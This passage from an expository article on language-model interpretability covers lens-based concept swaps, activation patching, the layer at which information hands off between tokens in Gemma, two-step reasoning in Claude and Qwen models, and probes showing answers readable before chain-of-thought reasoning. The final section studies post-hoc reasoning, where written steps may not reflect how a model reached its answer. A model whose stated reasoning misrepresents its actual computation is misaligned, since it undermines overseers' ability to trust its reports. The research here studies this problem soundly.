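"Texas" is just as readable at the last token, but swapping it there hardly ever gives the new capital. To find out at which layers each token matters, Zahedi and colleagues copied single cells from the Oakland run into the Dallas run, one layer at a time. Copying the city token's cell changed the answer only up to layer 24, and copying the last token's cell changed it only from layer 25 on.

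They call this change the handoff. Before it, later tokens can still get information from the city's cell, so an edit there affects the answer. Afterwards, the later tokens already hold that information, and the cell's content no longer affects the answer.

The handoff came slightly earlier in simpler prompts that gave five examples and then a country to complete with its capital. Replacing the cell for "Russia" with one from a prompt about Japan changed the answer to "Tokyo" up to layer 21, but the answer remained "Moscow" from layer 22 on. The handoff can come at a quite different depth in another model. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports that in a version of Qwen2.5 with 28 layers, blocking attention to the intermediate entity leaves answers intact only if the block starts at layer 24. That is 86% of the way up, compared with 62% to 74% in Gemma. A researcher therefore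 has to locate the handoff for each model and type of prompt before interpreting a failed edit.

At the last token, the swap fails but copying the whole cell succeeds. This may be because, from layer 25, the copied cell already contains information about the new capital, so the copy does not need the state to work. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that Gemma computes the capital from the state at the city token and does not use the state at the last token.

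On the Dallas prompt, the failed swap made the model answer "California" rather than California's capital, so the edit reached the output and did not fail simply because it was too weak. The last token may still hold the state in another direction that the model does use, or the edit at one layer may have come too late to affect the second step. The swap also worked in up to 22% of pairs in the world questions, so "not used" describes the U.S. results better than the world results.

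### Words that the cell holds and the lens misses

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a cell doesn't contain a word because the plot doesn't show it there. Zahedi and colleagues found that this inference can fail in four tasks that need only one step. Each prompt gave five examples and then a new item, such as "Q: France / A:". They swapped the item at its own token, this time with s = 2, and tested up to 100 pairs per task.

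| Task | Jacobian-lens swap | Random edit of equal size | Whole-cell copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 73% | 0% | 99% |
| Product to company | 45% | 1% | 95% |
| Word to antonym | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 1% | 0% | 88% |

These are the rates at the best layer for each edit. Picking that layer on a random half of the pairs and scoring the other half changed the rates by at most 5 percentage points.

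The copies show that the model uses the word at its own token in the last two tasks, although a researcher who relied on the swaps alone would conclude that it doesn't. The swaps are misleading here because the lens has no good direction for these words. At layer 4, it ranked the word about 200th at that word's own token, whereas it ranked a country first or second from layer 1. Across the 100 pairs in the paper's comparison, the worse the lens ranked the old word, the less the swap resembled the change made by the copy.

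Averaging probably causes this. The lens keeps only effects that a direction has in many contexts, and a word with many meanings has few such effects until the context settles which meaning applies. "Flat" has 24 senses in WordNet, a standard dictionary database, while "decorative" has one. Among the antonym and translation words, those with more senses tended to rank worse.

Gemma seems to settle on a word's meaning around layer 16, which leaves few layers before the handoff. The swap worked for only one of 100 antonym pairs. In the prompt "Q: undue / A:", replacing "undue" with "rural" at strength 4 gave "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. The lens first ranked "comfortable" in its top five at layer 23, after the handoff, so no layer was suitable for that swap. Researchers can therefore judge whether a failed swap means anything by checking whether the lens ranks the word highly at its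 own token.

Even the successful swaps changed the cell by only 1% to 5% of its length. If the two directions are perpendicular, the cell's cosine with the old word's direction was between 0.004 and 0.022. Chance alone typically gives about 0.02 in Gemma's 2,560 dimensions. So a heatmap of cosines could have looked like noise at a cell where the edit redirected the answer.

The best direction also depends on the purpose of the edit. Adding the logit-lens direction made the last token output a chosen word for at least 90% of items, starting between layers 6 and 8 depending on the task. The Jacobian-lens direction did as well only starting between layers 22 and 30. The two directions for the same word had an average cosine of 0.06 at layer 8, rising to 0.79 at layer 33. The residual connection carries the logit-lens direction almost unchanged to the output, where it raises the word's score.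 The Jacobian-lens direction is closer to what later tokens use when they take the word as an input.

### Intermediate steps in larger models

The evidence in *MicroLens* comes from one small model, but Gurnee and colleagues did similar experiments on Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps gave the new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

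Their formula allows for overlap between the two directions. If V is the matrix whose columns are the directions, and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the edit is

c = V⁺h,  h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where c holds the amounts of the two words in the cell and σ exchanges them. But they applied the swap at every token position and usually across a range of layers. Their success rates therefore show that the model uses the intermediate concept somewhere, and only an edit to a single cell, as in *MicroLens*, can show where.

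Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, repeated the two-step test on Qwen3.6-27B and got 52%. They also found that removing the direction for the concept a question was about left 72% of the model's correct answers unchanged, while removing an unrelated word's direction left all of them unchanged.

Arithmetic gives a clearer sequence of steps. For "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the Jacobian lens at the last token of Claude Opus 4.5 ranked 21 highest at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only in the last few layers. To check the order without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues took the average activation over prompts where an intermediate result had another value, subtracted the average for the true value, and added the difference at a single layer. Changing 21 this way altered the answer only at around 71% of the depth,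 changing 42 only at around 79%, and changing 49 only near the end. They sampled just 25 layers, so the first two bands are about two sampled layers apart and could be less distinct than they look.

The Claude models also had readable concepts that they did not use. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model eight passages in various languages and swapped the name of the language, for example from Spanish to French. The swap changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but the model still wrote fluent Spanish when they asked it to continue the passage. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in both tasks, so no one could have predicted from the picture which answers would change.

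This also counts against Wang and Reid's claim that the Jacobian lens cannot detect content that isn't influencing the next word. The lens is a fixed average over other texts, so it can decode a word whether or not the model uses that word in the current prompt. "Texas" at Gemma's last token is another example.

### Simpler explanations

A swap can succeed even if the model didn't take two steps. Nanda's review of the Claude experiments considers two alternatives. In the first, the model represents a general "Frenchness", which gives "France" when combined with a direction for countries and "Paris" when combined with a direction for capitals. The model would then combine two cues in parallel rather than find the country first and then look up its capital. In the second, the directions for "France" and "Paris" overlap, so swapping the country also swaps in some of the answer.

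Both explanations predict that swapping the answer will work at least as early in the network as swapping the intermediate concept. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. Nanda considers this good evidence against both explanations. But in Nanda's replication on Qwen, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts, so the argument may not apply to every model. The lens might also have worse directions for some answers in early layers, which would delay the effect of swapping them.

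The arithmetic prompt avoids this problem. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the number 63 into two different steps. Replacing 42 with 63 raised the probability of 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 raised the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the direction for 63 simply favoured one particular answer, both swaps should have raised the probability of the same number. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also made the model answer 70, as 21 × 3 + 7 requires. This is only one prompt, but overlap between directions can hardly explain all three results.

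Another worry is that the lens directions work only because they strongly affect the output, while the model normally relies on something else. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for each intermediate concept from average activations, without using the lens. They split it into a part made from 25 lens directions, which accounted for only 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. On 90 two-step questions, swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the lens part at its normal value, the success rate fell to 6%, which suggests that most of the remainder's effect passed through the lens directions later in the network.

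Zahedi and colleagues did not compare swaps of the state with swaps of its capital, so the overlap explanation is harder to exclude for Gemma. The failed swap at the last token is weak evidence against it. If the direction for "California" contained much of "Sacramento", adding it there should have made the model favour the capital, but the model named the state. In the world questions, the early appearance of the capital suggests a shortcut, yet swapping the country worked 98% of the time. The model may have both routes, as Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, and a strong swap may override the shortcut.

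### Answers that are readable before the reasoning

A model's answer may already be readable in the question, before the model writes out its reasoning. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma 400 questions to answer step by step and kept the 258 it got right. They counted an answer as readable if a lens ranked it first in any cell before the first word of the reasoning.

| Type of question | Correct, out of 100 | Readable, logit lens | Readable, Jacobian lens |
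|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 80 | 89% | 92% |
| Two facts | 44 | 39% | 43% |
| Several steps in a row | 73 | 53% | 63% |
| Putting objects in order | 61 | 7% | 5% |

Searching every cell gives a word many chances to come first by accident. A plausible wrong answer had the same chances but came first in at most 5% of questions of the first three types, so accidents explain little of the result. In the ordering puzzles, the wrong answer came first in 16% to 20% of cases, more often than the right one, so Gemma apparently solves those puzzles only while writing.

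One prompt asked for the capital of the country where the Sydney Opera House stands, then told the model to think step by step. At the question mark, the Jacobian lens ranked "Canberra" first from layer 25. The model had not yet processed the instruction to think step by step, and a direct answer would have been a natural continuation. The reading shows that Gemma can find the capital without written steps. Zahedi and colleagues did not use edits to test whether Gemma uses that result once it starts reasoning.

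Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, came closer to testing it. They trained probes on the last token before the reasoning in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The probes predicted the final yes-or-no answer very well on most tasks but did worst on logical deduction, consistent with the results on Gemma's ordering puzzles. Adding the probe's direction while the model wrote often reversed its answer, and more often than adding perpendicular directions of equal length. However, they added it at every written token, including those of the answer, and they acknowledge that the edit may have acted directly on the choice of the final word.

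An early answer can also change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when they inserted misleading reasoning on a task about anachronisms, more than half of the answers changed in every model.

Once a model has begun reasoning, researchers can mistake the word it is about to write for a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes on the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate. The probes identified that candidate 96.6% of the time but the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. In another model, with a different task and probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate, so the pattern is not general, but researchers should still test for both.

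To test whether the model uses an early answer, a researcher could replace that answer with a different one in the question's cells only, then let the model write its reasoning and final answer. If the reasoning changed to support the new answer, the early answer would have influenced the written steps. If the model wrote the original steps but still gave the new answer, the influence would have bypassed them. Two more tests could separate these routes. The researcher could edit the question's cells while keeping the original reasoning text fixed, so that any change in the answer would have to come through attention to the question. The researcher could also give the reasoning from the edited run to an unedited model, where a change in the answer would have to come through the text.

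The swap would have to cover every cell where the answer is readable, since the model could otherwise use an unedited copy. It would also need a positive control, such as showing that the same swap changes the answer when the model responds without reasoning. Han and colleagues tried their own interventions, but these failed the checks the team had set, so they drew no conclusion about whether the model had made a decision.
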